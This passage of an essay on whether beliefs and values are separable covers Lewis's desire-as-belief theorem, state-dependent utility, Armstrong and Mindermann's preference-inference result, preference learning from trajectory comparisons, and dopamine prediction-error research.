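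Claim 1 could still be true in this case, because the woman's belief and her desire remain two states. Claim 2 would be hard to maintain, since a belief about the future would have given her a desire that does not derive from any earlier one. A Humean will reply that nearly everyone has a standing desire for their own future welfare. The two sides disagree most clearly about a man who knows that he will be in pain next year and does not care. Nagel would say he is failing to respond to a reason, whereas a Humean can say he merely lacks a desire most people have. Both would expect the same behaviour from him, so observing him would not settle the disagreement.

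John McDowell goes further in connecting moral understanding with action. Noordhof explains that, for McDowell, a virtuous person perceives moral requirements that other people miss. Suppose two guests at a party notice a shy man standing alone. One sees that somebody ought to talk to him, and does so. The other could report that the man is shy and alone but feels no pull to do anything. A Humean would say that both guests know the same facts and only one has a kind desire. McDowell would say that the unmoved guest has not fully seen the situation, because anyone who saw it as the kind guest does would find a reason to act.

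The Humean description assumes that we can divide what the kind guest sees into neutral facts and an attitude towards them. This assumption also causes problems with words such as "cruel". But McDowell's description has a weakness too, because an exhausted nurse may know exactly which patient needs comforting and be unable to care. McDowell has to say that she no longer sees the patient's need as clearly, even if she can describe it as well as ever. Noordhof thinks Smith is in a similar position, because Smith has to treat people who fail to act as departing from reason, much as McDowell treats them as departing from virtue.

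### Besires

If a belief could motivate without any separate desire, it might be a besire, a single state that is both a belief and a desire, neither of which could exist without the other. Edwards (2011), in *The Many Faces of Besire Theory*, traces the word to the philosopher J. E. J. Altham. The idea appeals to philosophers because moral judgements seem to be true or false, as beliefs are, and also seem to move people, as desires do. If no belief can motivate by itself, it is hard to see how a moral judgement could have both features.

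Smith called the idea of a besire, a state with both directions of fit, "just plain incoherent". He argued from his window example that if a person had a besire that the window was shut and then saw that it was open, the besire would tend both to disappear and to persist, which is impossible.

The standard reply is that the two directions of fit concern different contents. Someone who judges that racism is wrong believes that racism is wrong. As Holton points out, she also desires that there be less racism, not that racism be made wrong. Seeing a racist act gives her no reason to drop the belief, but it shows her that the desire is unsatisfied. A single state could therefore have both directions of fit without contradiction. Law attributes a reply of this kind to Margaret Little, and it seems to defeat the charge of incoherence.

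Law tries to show that even a state with one content could have both directions of fit. Suppose someone offers you a fortune to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you manage it. You ought to give up the belief because the evidence is against it, and you ought to keep it because it pays, and these are different senses of "ought". This argument is less convincing, because the fortune gives you a reason to have the belief but doesn't make you want there to be pixies on the wall.

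*A State of Besire* (2021) presents hope as a real example of a besire. In the paper, a novelist who has sold twenty copies and hopes for the Nobel prize has a groundless hope, although merely wanting the prize would not be groundless. Hope also ends when the evidence against it becomes conclusive. But a man whose boss has refused him a rise can keep hoping for one until he sees his next pay cheque, although he would have stopped believing in it sooner. The paper also compares Vera and Alex, who each have a lottery ticket, want to win, and think they are unlikely to. Alex keeps imagining what he would buy and looks forward to the draw, but Vera does not let herself hope. Since they share the same belief and desire, hope must be more than the two combined.

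Hope could still be made up of separate parts, because the difference between Vera and Alex could lie in their attention. Alex dwells on winning, while Vera avoids thinking about it. Hope would then consist of a belief, a desire and a habit of attention, and people could lose any one of these and keep the rest.

Holton says that without the charge of incoherence, Smith's remaining objection is that besires explain nothing that beliefs and desires do not explain separately. The best evidence against this objection would be moral judgements that nobody ever keeps after losing the motivation to act on them. The nurse and some patients with brain injuries seem to have kept their judgements without the motivation, but a defender of besires can say that they now hold a different, weaker judgement. If moral judgements are besires, someone who changes her mind about whether racism is wrong thereby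 changes what she wants, and claim 1 is false of her moral values. Her other desires could still be separate from her beliefs.

### Lewis's theorem

Lewis thought that decision theory could refute a simple form of the opposing view, whether one describes it as a single state with two roles or as two states that always go together. On this view, a rational person desires something exactly as strongly as she believes that it would be good. Let $p$ be the statement that a town will build a bypass, and let $G$ be the statement that it would be good if the town built it. If $U$ measures a resident's desires on a scale from 0 to 1 and $P$ is her probability, the desire-as-belief thesis is

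$$U(p) = P(G)$$

Lewis combined this with a requirement called invariance. Learning that $p$ is true should not change how much a person desires $p$. Writing $U_p$ for her desires after she learns $p$, this means that

$$U_p(p) = U(p)$$

The thesis has to hold after she learns $p$ as well as before. When she learns $p$, her probability for $G$ becomes $P(G \mid p)$, the probability of $G$ given $p$. So the thesis makes $U_p(p)$ equal to $P(G \mid p)$, and invariance then requires that

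$$P(G \mid p) = P(G)$$

In words, learning whether the town builds the bypass must not change how likely she thinks it is that the bypass would be good. Her opinions may satisfy this condition at first, but new information can easily upset it. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) gives a simple way to show this. Suppose the resident begins with four equally likely cases. Then a reliable friend who knows the council tells her that it never builds a road that would be good. This rules out the case in which $p$ and $G$ are both true.

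| Case | At first | After the friend's news | After also learning that the town will build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built, and good | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Built, and not good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Not built, but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Not built, and would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Probability that it would be good** | **1/2** | **1/3** | **0** |

According to the thesis, her desire for the bypass is 1/3 after the friend's news and would fall to 0 if she then learned that the town will build it. But under invariance, learning this can't change her desire, so her desire must already be 0 after the friend's news, which contradicts the value of 1/3.

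The problem arises even if the cases are not equally likely. If $p$ and $G$ start out independent, with probabilities $a$ and $b$ strictly between 0 and 1, the friend's news changes the probability of $G$ to $b(1-a)/(1-ab)$. This is more than 0, but the probability of $G$ given $p$ is now 0. The problem also arises if the cases start out equally likely and the resident learns instead that at least one of $p$ and $G$ is true. The thesis would then set her desire at 2/3, while invariance would require 1/2.

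Lewis concluded that the thesis is false, but one could reject invariance instead. His reason for accepting invariance starts from complete possibilities, which specify everything relevant, including what is good. If each complete possibility $w$ has a fixed value, then the desirability of $p$ is an average:

$$U(p) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid p)\,U(w)$$

Learning $p$ does not change any of the weights $P(w \mid p)$, so it does not change the average. Lewis illustrates these fixed values with a possibility in which pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to be in agony forever. He gives this possibility almost no probability, but says he has to value it highly because it includes the hypothesis that pain is good. Most people would presumably recoil from it regardless of what is good in it, which suggests that their values are not simply beliefs about what is good.

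### Replies that reject invariance or move the target

Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley argue in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) that invariance is false in Jeffrey's decision theory, the theory Lewis used. On the usual interpretation, Jeffrey's numbers measure how welcome a piece of news would be. Suppose a job is worth 10 to an applicant and not getting it is worth 0. If she has an even chance, she expects 5, so the news that she has the job is worth 5 more than she expected. If her chance is 90%, the news is worth only 1 more, and once she is certain, it is worth nothing. Her desire for the job has changed with its probability, which violates invariance.

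But the job is still worth 10 more to her than not getting it. The zero of the scale has moved, and Stefánsson and Bradley agree that her ranking of complete possibilities need not change. So one can reject invariance for this reason and still believe that learning does not change basic values.

They also object to the thesis in its simple form. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are 95% sure that it would be good to save Ann, so by the thesis your desire to save her is 0.95. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, which would require a probability of 1.9, but a probability can't exceed 1. The simple thesis fails because it treats everything as either good or not good. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) had already proposed a better version, that people should desire things in proportion to the good they expect from them. He thinks that Humeans and their opponents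 should both accept this. If so, accepting it won't settle their dispute, because they will still disagree about whether people's desires make a possibility good.

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, keep the match between desire and belief but reject the assumption that "good" always picks out the same possibilities. If what counts as good depends partly on the state of mind of the person judging, the resident's statement that the bypass would be good may have a different content after she hears her friend's news. The figures of 1/3 and 0 would then refer to different statements. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, because almost any desire can be matched with some statement that has the right probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that several ethical theories give independent reasons to treat goodness this way. Even so, the reply does little to show whether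 the resident's values have changed. If the meaning of "good" changes with her opinions, her desires could always match her beliefs about goodness, however much she had changed.

Among other replies to the theorem, Byrne and Hájek (1997) suggest in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* that it applies only to ideally rational agents. People do not update their probabilities perfectly, so even if the theorem proves that perfect reasoners cannot match their desires to their beliefs about the good, human beings might sometimes do so, roughly and inconsistently.

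### When facts are evidence about what is good

Bradley and List's own escape says most about clean separation. They split each complete possibility into a factual state $f$, such as all the physical facts, and an evaluative state $v$, which contains the truth about what is good. They then assume that the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of the two parts:

$$P(f, v) = P_F(f) \times P_V(v)$$

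If $p$ is purely factual and $G$ is purely evaluative, then $P(G \mid p) = P(p)P(G)/P(p) = P(G)$, which is the independence that Lewis's argument requires. This independence also holds after any purely factual discovery. Suppose the resident learns that the council has bought the land, and her probability that the town will build the bypass rises from 1/2 to 9/10. The four cases now have probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and the probability that the bypass would be good is still 1/2, whether or not the town builds it. Her desire stays at 1/2 and the conflict disappears. The friend's news about the council mixes fact and value, so it is not a counterexample to Bradley and List's result, which covers only purely factual learning.

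This product condition is an exact statement of claim 2. Under it, every factual discovery changes $P_F$ and leaves $P_V$ unchanged. Yet on the desire-as-belief thesis, the resident's values are, or at least always match, some of her beliefs. So claim 2 could be true even if claim 1 were false, and a defender of besires could still believe that learning facts never changes anyone's basic values.

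The condition is plausible only if the evaluative part contains basic standards. Whether a bypass would be good depends on the traffic and the noise, so in a realistic case the resident's evaluative state would contain something like how much quiet matters compared with speed. In Bradley and List's decathlon example, the factual state contains each athlete's times and distances, and the evaluative state contains the rule for judging from these how good an athlete is. Learning that an athlete ran faster than expected changes one's opinion of the athlete but not of the rule.

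Even for basic standards, the condition fails whenever a fact is evidence about what is good. Suppose the student is undecided, and gives a probability of 1/2 to the view that animal suffering matters in itself. She has a thoughtful friend who has spent years on the question. She thinks there is a 60% chance that he would give up meat if the view is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. Then she learns that he has given it up. Her probability for the view should rise to

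$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.75$$

Learning a plain fact about what her friend eats has changed her opinion about a basic standard. Under the product condition, that opinion would have stayed at 1/2. To satisfy the condition, she would have to treat other people's considered judgements, and facts about how she came by her own, as no evidence about what matters. Some philosophers also think that the facts completely determine what is good, so that the two parts of a possibility can't vary independently. Bradley and List reply that someone who does not know the correct moral theory can still regard many combinations as possible. That is true, but the same uncertainty gives her a reason to take her friend's opinion into account.

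If learning $p$ is evidence about whether $p$ is good, Bradley and List see no reason to insist that a person's desire for $p$ stay the same after learning it. It is unsurprising that the desire becomes stronger or weaker. Someone who thinks that desires follow beliefs about the good can therefore keep that view by accepting that learning facts sometimes changes basic values.

A Humean can avoid the calculation by denying that the student's basic values are beliefs. If caring about animals is a desire, it is neither true nor false, so her friend's diet can't be evidence for it. But many people reconsider what they care about when someone they respect has thought hard and disagrees. Sinhababu's principle requires any reasoning of this kind to start from a desire, perhaps the student's wish to care about what she would care about after thinking for as many years as her friend has.

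## Whether behaviour can show which part is belief and which is value

Several disputes about belief and desire end with two accounts of a person that predict the same behaviour. Decision theorists have a general version of this problem, in which an observer can explain any choices a person makes by attributing different beliefs to them, provided the attributed values change to compensate.

Suppose a walker thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. Taking an umbrella is worth 8 to her if it rains and 6 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. We can double the weight on rain from 0.3 to 0.6 and keep the weight on dry weather at 0.7. These weights add up to 1.3, so dividing them by 1.3 gives probabilities of about 0.46 for rain and 0.54 for dry weather. We then halve every utility in rain.

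| | Chance of rain | Umbrella (rain, dry) | No umbrella (rain, dry) | Expected utility with umbrella | Expected utility without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 0.30 | 8, 6 | 0, 10 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| Second description | 0.46 | 4, 6 | 0, 10 | 5.1 | 5.4 |

She leaves the umbrella at home on both descriptions. The second divides both expected utilities by 1.3, and would do the same to any other option she might consider, so it never changes a choice. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general form. If $p$ and $q$ are two sets of probabilities that rule out no state, and $f(s)$ is the outcome of option $f$ in state $s$, then

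$$\sum_{s} p(s)\,u(f(s)) = \sum_{s} q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(f(s))\right]$$

The expression in square brackets is the new utility, which depends on the state as well as the outcome. If winning £10 was worth 2 to the walker in any weather, it is now worth 1 in rain and 2 in the dry. Most people would reject the second description because rain does not make money less useful.

### Savage's assumption

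Savage obtained a single set of probabilities by assuming that the utility of an outcome is the same in every state. Checking whether someone's choices satisfy his axioms, including the one violated in the lemonade and cocoa example, tests part of this assumption. Another axiom requires that someone who would rather bet on one event than another keeps that preference whatever the prize.

*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) shows how much the axioms miss, using a case that Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Suppose Mr Smith, a surgeon, thinks the chances are even that his wife's coming operation will cure her or kill her. She would like to know what he really thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the result.

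If his wife's death would make him more cautious about money, his bets may show it. Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to live or die, and a prize of $x$ dollars is worth $x$ to him if she lives and $\sqrt{x}$ if she dies. He can bet that she dies, or that she lives and he also wins a one-in-five draw. With 100 dollars at stake, the bet on death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. With 9 dollars at stake, the bet on death is worth 1.5 and the other 0.9. His preferred bet changes with the size of the prize, which violates Savage's axiom.

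But suppose he would enjoy money half as much without her. His bets now satisfy every axiom, yet Savage's method gives the wrong answer. A dollar counts for 0.5 × 1 if she lives and 0.5 × 0.5 if she dies, so he bets like someone who values money equally in both cases and thinks she has a two-thirds chance of surviving. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, Savage's method implies that he is certain she will live.

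An example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, which Baccelli's later paper adapts, shows that the problem does not depend on grief. After an election, a pound will be worth one euro if party A wins and half a euro if party B wins. A man is indifferent between winning £100 if A wins and winning £100 if B wins. If a pound is worth the same to him either way, he thinks the parties are equally likely to win. But in euros, the same bets pay €100 if A wins and €50 if B wins. If a euro is worth the same to him either way, he thinks B has a two-thirds chance. His indifference fits both assumptions equally well.

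The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls the assumption of constant utility a convention because it does not follow from the axioms and has no consequences for behaviour. Without it, the probabilities in Savage's framework are no longer unique, according to Karni and Schmeidler's *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*. Savage wrote to Aumann that the problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

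That was a reasonable attitude for someone who wanted to predict choices, because all the descriptions predict the same choices. It is less reasonable for Mrs Smith, who may decide whether to have the operation based on her husband's opinion.

### Rotating Jeffrey's two scales

Jeffrey's theory does not divide the world into states and outcomes, so Savage's assumption does not apply to it. The researcher Abram Demski explains the consequences in *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*. Each event $E$ has a probability $P(E)$ and an expected utility $V(E)$, and their product is $Q(E) = P(E)V(E)$. If each event is plotted with $P$ on the horizontal axis and $Q$ on the vertical, its expected utility is the slope of the line from the origin to its point. If two events cannot both happen, adding their coordinates gives the point for the event that one or the other happens.

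Rotating the picture about the origin preserves these sums. It also keeps the slopes in the same order, as long as no point crosses the vertical axis. So the rotated picture represents the same preferences, but with different probabilities and utilities.

Demski's example is a traveller choosing between a left and a right path. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left to a swamp. The traveller starts by giving all four combinations the same probability. Rotating the picture by 30 degrees, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives these figures:

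| Event | Probability before | Utility before | Probability after | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

The left path has a higher expected utility than the right path both before the rotation (0.25 against −0.25) and after it (0.97 against 0.29). But before the rotation, the traveller thought that the choice of path had no connection with which world it was. After the rotation, the chance of being in Left World is 25% if the traveller goes left and 69% if the traveller goes right.

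Demski agrees that this correlation is weird but thinks it is cheating for axioms like Savage's to rule it out. A commenter objected that one can define probability first, from rules for consistent belief, and introduce utility afterwards. That seems right for anyone who already has beliefs apart from preferences, but it does not help an observer who knows only the traveller's preferences.

Demski later drew a more interesting lesson from the example: an agent could estimate how good each event would be without having a utility function that produces those estimates. People find it fairly easy to compare two events, but almost impossible to compare two complete descriptions of the world. If people are like such an agent, theorists may be adding the division between probability and utility to human preferences rather than finding it there.

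### Any goal fits any behaviour

So far, the person has chosen rationally. Real people make mistakes, and once the observer allows for them, many more descriptions fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's reasoning and biases, so it would have to contain false beliefs too. They then assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

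Even this observer can't work out what the person wants. For any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The proof takes one line, because $p$ can be a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

Scientists usually deal with too many possible explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. They find that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. Here is how each would describe the student who gave up meat:

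| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because every action scores 0 | She does what she does regardless of what she wants |
| To do exactly what she does, because that action always scores 1 and the others 0 | She always takes the action with the highest score |
| To do anything else, because the action she takes always scores −1 and the others 0 | She always takes the action with the lowest score |

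These three absurd pairs are simple because any complete account of what she wants and how she plans implies what she will do. A program for the most sensible account can therefore also generate her behaviour, and a few more lines turn that behaviour into any of the three pairs. So no account can be much shorter than these pairs.

Suppose the sensible account is that the student cares about pigs and is fairly good at acting on that concern. Her behaviour also fits the reverse account, in which she wants pigs to suffer and is just as good at frustrating her own wishes. This account differs from the sensible one only by reversing both her values and how she acts on them, so simplicity gives almost no reason to reject it.

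All this depends on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the sensible account is very short. The result holds only for reasonable languages, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is much longer than the absurd ones. One of their reasons is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible account would have to include such details, but so would the absurd ones, because the details are part of the behaviour. The sensible account is longer only if it takes extra information to decide which behaviour counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does, because judgements of rationality differ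 between cultures and even within one person at different times. This is suggestive, but such disagreement is weak evidence about how complicated the right answer is.

Acting on a guess about another person's goals could do a lot of harm, because whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes that action at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. Yet people judge what others want every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions cannot come from observation alone.

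Asking the student what she wants does not avoid the problem. Speaking is a kind of behaviour, so her saying "I hate cruelty" is consistent with any values, given a suitable planner. To treat her words as evidence of her values, we have to make a sensible assumption about her planner, namely that people usually try to tell the truth about what they want and are reasonably good at it.

### Recovering beliefs with a proxy

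If behaviour alone can't separate beliefs from values, the next best thing is to find assumptions that are easier to accept than Savage's. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, starts with another example about a married couple. A man is paralysed, and his wife does not know whether he will recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs 10,000 dollars and pays 100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she would probably get more out of money if he recovered.

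Tsakas adds a second uncertainty, which he calls a proxy. The husband is in a drug trial, with a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. Suppose the wife's bets show that she would put the chance that he got the drug at 80% if he recovered and at 40% if he stayed paralysed. Money is worth more to her if he recovers, but this doesn't affect these estimates, because each bet concerns only one of the two cases, and within that case money is worth the same to her whether he got the drug or the placebo.

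Let $x$ be her probability that he will recover now that he is in the trial. Her overall probability that he got the drug must be 50%, so

$$0.8x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.5$$

which gives $x = 0.25$. Her joint probabilities are then:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If he got the placebo, the trial makes no difference to him, so her belief in that case is the one she would have had without the trial. It is 0.05 / 0.50, or 10%, far below the 90% that her insurance choice seemed to reveal. In an earlier version of the paper, Tsakas (2023) calculates that for a 10% belief to fit that choice, money must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

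The method needs four conditions. The wife must not care which treatment her husband got once she knows whether he has recovered. She must also think that the placebo leaves his chances of recovery unchanged, accept that the odds of getting the drug are even, and think that the drug makes a difference. Her choices can test the last condition if we assume the first, but they can't confirm any of the other three. Tsakas compares this to the way economists replace an implausible assumption about one variable with a more plausible one about another. For instance, if the placebo might affect the husband, an observer could instead use a gene that half of all men carry and that affects recovery.

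Trusting the method's answer blindly would be a mistake, because a figure like 81 could equally be evidence that one of the method's conditions is false. But those conditions are easier to believe than the claim that a wife values money the same whether or not her husband recovers.

### Other ways to recover beliefs and goals

Baccelli also explains a result by Karni and Schmeidler, who would ask Mr Smith to compare imaginary prospects such as "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded" and "50 dollars and the operation has failed", or lotteries between them with stated odds. Since the odds are given, his answers reflect only his values, and an observer can then work out his beliefs from his ordinary bets. But nobody can offer him a real choice between his wife living and dying. Baccelli concludes that every complete solution has to rely on something beyond real choices, as this one does.

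In a later paper, Baccelli finds a partial exception for people who do not maximise expected utility. Suppose the walker thinks the chance of rain is between 30% and 50%, and judges each option by whichever of those figures gives it the lower score. She uses 30% for taking the umbrella, which scores 6.6, and 50% for leaving it, which scores 5. Doubling the weight on rain and halving the utilities in rain now divides the first score by 1.3 and the second by 1.5. Because the scores no longer shrink in proportion, the ranking of two close options could change, so her choices can rule out the new description. The same can happen when people influence the events they bet on.

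This works only if the utility of an outcome does not depend on which option the person chose. The range from 30% to 50% may reflect her dislike of uncertainty as well as her beliefs. It would be odd if observers could separate belief from value only in people whose measured beliefs contain some of their attitudes.

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) try to recover goals from people whose beliefs may be wrong. They study AI systems that learn what people want by asking them which of two short clips of behaviour is better. In their example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach some treasure quickly. One clip shows the robot taking a single step left, and a longer one shows it moving towards the treasure. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will choose the longer clip. Someone who thinks that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right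 may choose the step left, because it would be a shortcut.

If the grid has no such shortcut, an observer who assumes the person knows this will conclude that the person likes the left edge for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy avoid this mistake by scoring each clip as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

where $r$ is the reward for each action $a_t$ in each state $s_t$ during the clip, and $V$ is how well the person expects things to go from the final state $s_T$. The person's false belief about the shortcut affects $V$ and leaves $r$ alone. One can see why the two can be separated by comparing clips that end in the same place. Their values of $V$ cancel, so a preference between them depends only on $r$.

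They prove that an $r$ recovered in this way also gives the person's preferences about complete futures, even if the person's beliefs are false. The proof assumes that some reward function represents those preferences. It also assumes that the person judges every clip by imagining how it would continue, always using the same beliefs about how the world works and how the robot will act. Under those beliefs, where the robot starts must not affect how often it visits each place in the long run.

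This supports the suggestion that a brain might store something like $V$ and no separate record of its goals, because it shows that goals can sometimes be worked out from such estimates. It does not overturn Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because if people always chose the clip they thought worse, the same method would recover their goals with the sign reversed.

Recent work in economics and statistics also relies heavily on assumptions to separate beliefs from values. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) assumes that people's expectations match the observed frequencies, so only their utilities and impatience remain to be inferred from their choices. If the walker's beliefs were wrong, this approach would misattribute their effects to her utilities. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) considers how often a person chooses an uncertain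 option over lotteries with known odds. In its model, where utilities do not depend on the state of the world, these frequencies determine both the person's utilities and how the person's beliefs vary with new information.

Without such help, belief and value are harder to separate. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves that comparisons made only within a single state leave both probability and utility undetermined. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies decision theory to language models, finds that choices under uncertainty can reveal the expected utility of each option quite precisely while giving little information about how it divides into belief and utility. The paper does not claim that separating them is impossible.

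### A change of belief or a change of value

Claim 2 of clean separation, that learning facts leaves basic values alone, is about changes over time, and these are just as ambiguous. Suppose the walker hears a forecast that is twice as likely on rainy days as on dry ones. The odds of rain rise from 3:7 to 6:7, so taking the umbrella is now worth about 6.9 and leaving it about 5.4, and she takes it. An observer could say instead that she still thinks there is a 30% chance of rain but now cares twice as much about everything that happens in rain. Then taking the umbrella scores 0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 6 = 9 and leaving it scores 7, the same ratio as in the first explanation.

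Nobody would believe this about the walker, because forecasts are about the weather. The student's case is harder. Suppose she thought, before reading the essay, that there was a 20% chance that farmed pigs suffer badly, and that eating pork would be 10 units bad if they did. The expected badness was 2 and her enjoyment of pork was worth 3, so she ate it. Afterwards she might put the chance at 60%, or she might still put it at 20% but care three times as much. Either change raises the expected badness to 6, so her choices about pork would be identical. This ambiguity supports neither side, though Taylor counts it against claim 2.

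Evidence from the student's other choices would help. If she also started paying more to protect dogs, whose suffering she had never doubted, that would suggest a change in what she cares about. If she became willing to bet more money that inspectors would find pigs in pain, that would suggest a change of belief. The second test assumes that money is worth the same to her whatever the inspectors find, which is fairly safe for a student making a small bet, though not for Mr Smith. A sceptic could still redescribe both results, and the theorems prove that he could do so consistently, but they give no reason to think he would be right.

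Tsakas's method would be less useful here than it looks, because it assumes that the person has a definite belief to find. Tsakas also notes that, in his framework, new information changes beliefs but not tastes. The method therefore assumes claim 2 and cannot test it.

The two parts may still exist even if choices can't identify them. Suppose one calculator multiplies 2 by 6, another multiplies 3 by 4, and a third only stores the number 12. All three display 12, but the first two contain a pair of factors and the third does not, which someone could discover by opening them. Similarly, people with separate beliefs and values could choose exactly like people who have only Demski's estimates of how good each event would be, so choices alone can't settle Claim 1, that beliefs and values are different kinds of state.

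Evidence from inside the brain can therefore help distinguish beliefs from values in ways that behaviour cannot. Suppose one signal in the walker's brain changed with the forecast but not with how much she minded getting wet, while another changed with how much she minded but not with the forecast. It would be reasonable to call the first a belief about rain and the second a value, even though a different pair of numbers would predict her choices equally well. Classifying the signals this way would still require a view about what makes a signal a belief, but the signals would rule out many descriptions that her choices allow.

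## Beliefs and desires in the brain

For about thirty years, neuroscientists have measured brain signals that look like values, mostly in rats and monkeys. Their results are relevant to two of Taylor's premises: that the brain has no separate compartment for values, and that the parts most like values may hold estimates that change with experience. The results are also relevant to claim 1, which the walker's choices alone could not settle.

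### Reward and learned value

In this research, reward is the signal that trains the brain, such as its response to a sweet taste. Learned value is the brain's estimate, built from experience, of how much reward something will bring. Neuroscientists call the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward the brain expected the reward prediction error. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* (2026), a study of monkeys, uses a simple rule for updating a learned value:

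$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(R_t - V_t)$$

Here $V_t$ is the estimate before experience number $t$, $R_t$ is the reward, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the estimate changes. Suppose a woman tries a new café, expecting the coffee to be worth 4 to her, and it is worth 8. The prediction error is 4. If $\alpha$ is 0.25, her estimate rises by 1, to 5. A second coffee worth 8 gives an error of 3 and raises the estimate to 5.75. The errors shrink as the estimate approaches 8, and when the coffee is exactly as good as she expects, the estimate stops changing.

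*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reviews the evidence that dopamine-releasing cells in the midbrain carry this error. In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that 55 to 80% of the dopamine cells they recorded in macaques fired more when a reward was unexpected, fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and did not react to a fully expected reward. Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. An animal that already knows that one cue predicts an outcome normally learns nothing about a second cue presented alongside it, because the outcome is no surprise. But when Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine cells, the rats did learn about the second cue.

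A learned value combines what someone wants with what she has found out. If the woman's estimate for the café is about 6, each coffee there may be worth 6 to her, or it may be worth 12 but she finds the café shut half the time and gets nothing. If she hears that the café will now open every day, her estimate should stay at 6 in the first case and double in the second, but the estimate alone doesn't show which case she is in.

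This supports Taylor's second premise, at least for values of this kind. However, whatever produces the reward $R$ could still be a separate value component.

### Planning with a model

Storing estimates like this is called model-free learning. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* explains that model-free learning accounts well for habits, but that model-based learning better explains how animals adapt quickly when things change. In model-based learning, the animal learns what leads to what and evaluates an action by working through its consequences.

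de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other outcomes. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her, a sore arm is worth −2, and she thinks the vaccine lowers her chance of flu from 30% to 10%. Then

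$$V(\text{vaccine}) = -2 + (0.30 - 0.10) \times 100 = 18$$

If Miriam reads that this year's vaccine does not work, the value she places on getting vaccinated drops to −2 at once. A model-free learner would have to get vaccinated and catch flu, probably several times, before its estimate fell that far. Miriam's dislike of flu stays at −100, so her probabilities and utilities are as distinct as the walker's.

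However, the −100 may be partly an estimate. If Miriam dreads flu mainly because she would lose a week's pay, learning that her employer offers sick pay would change that figure too. Model-based planning separates outcomes from their worth only at the level of detail the person uses to plan.

In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found signs of both kinds of learning in rats. They first presented cue A followed by cue B, and cue C followed by cue D, without any food. Then they gave the rats food after B but not after D. In the final test, the rats went to the food port more during A than during C, although food had never followed either. The rats seem to have combined their earlier knowledge that B follows A with B's new value.

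In eight other rats, the researchers switched off part of the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, during the final test. These rats still responded more to B than to D, but not clearly more to A than to C. So they could still use a value they had learned directly, but apparently not one they had to work out. The groups were small, but earlier experiments that disabled the same region by other methods gave the same result.

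The dopamine recordings from this experiment fit less well with the idea that the brain has a separate part for values. In the first stage, when there was no food to predict, the rats' brains released dopamine at the start of every cue. With repetition, the response to B and D, which the rats could predict, shrank more than the response to A and C. When the researchers reversed the order of the cues in five further rats, the response to B and D returned immediately. So a dopamine signal that many researchers had taken to be about reward also responds to errors in predicting plain facts.

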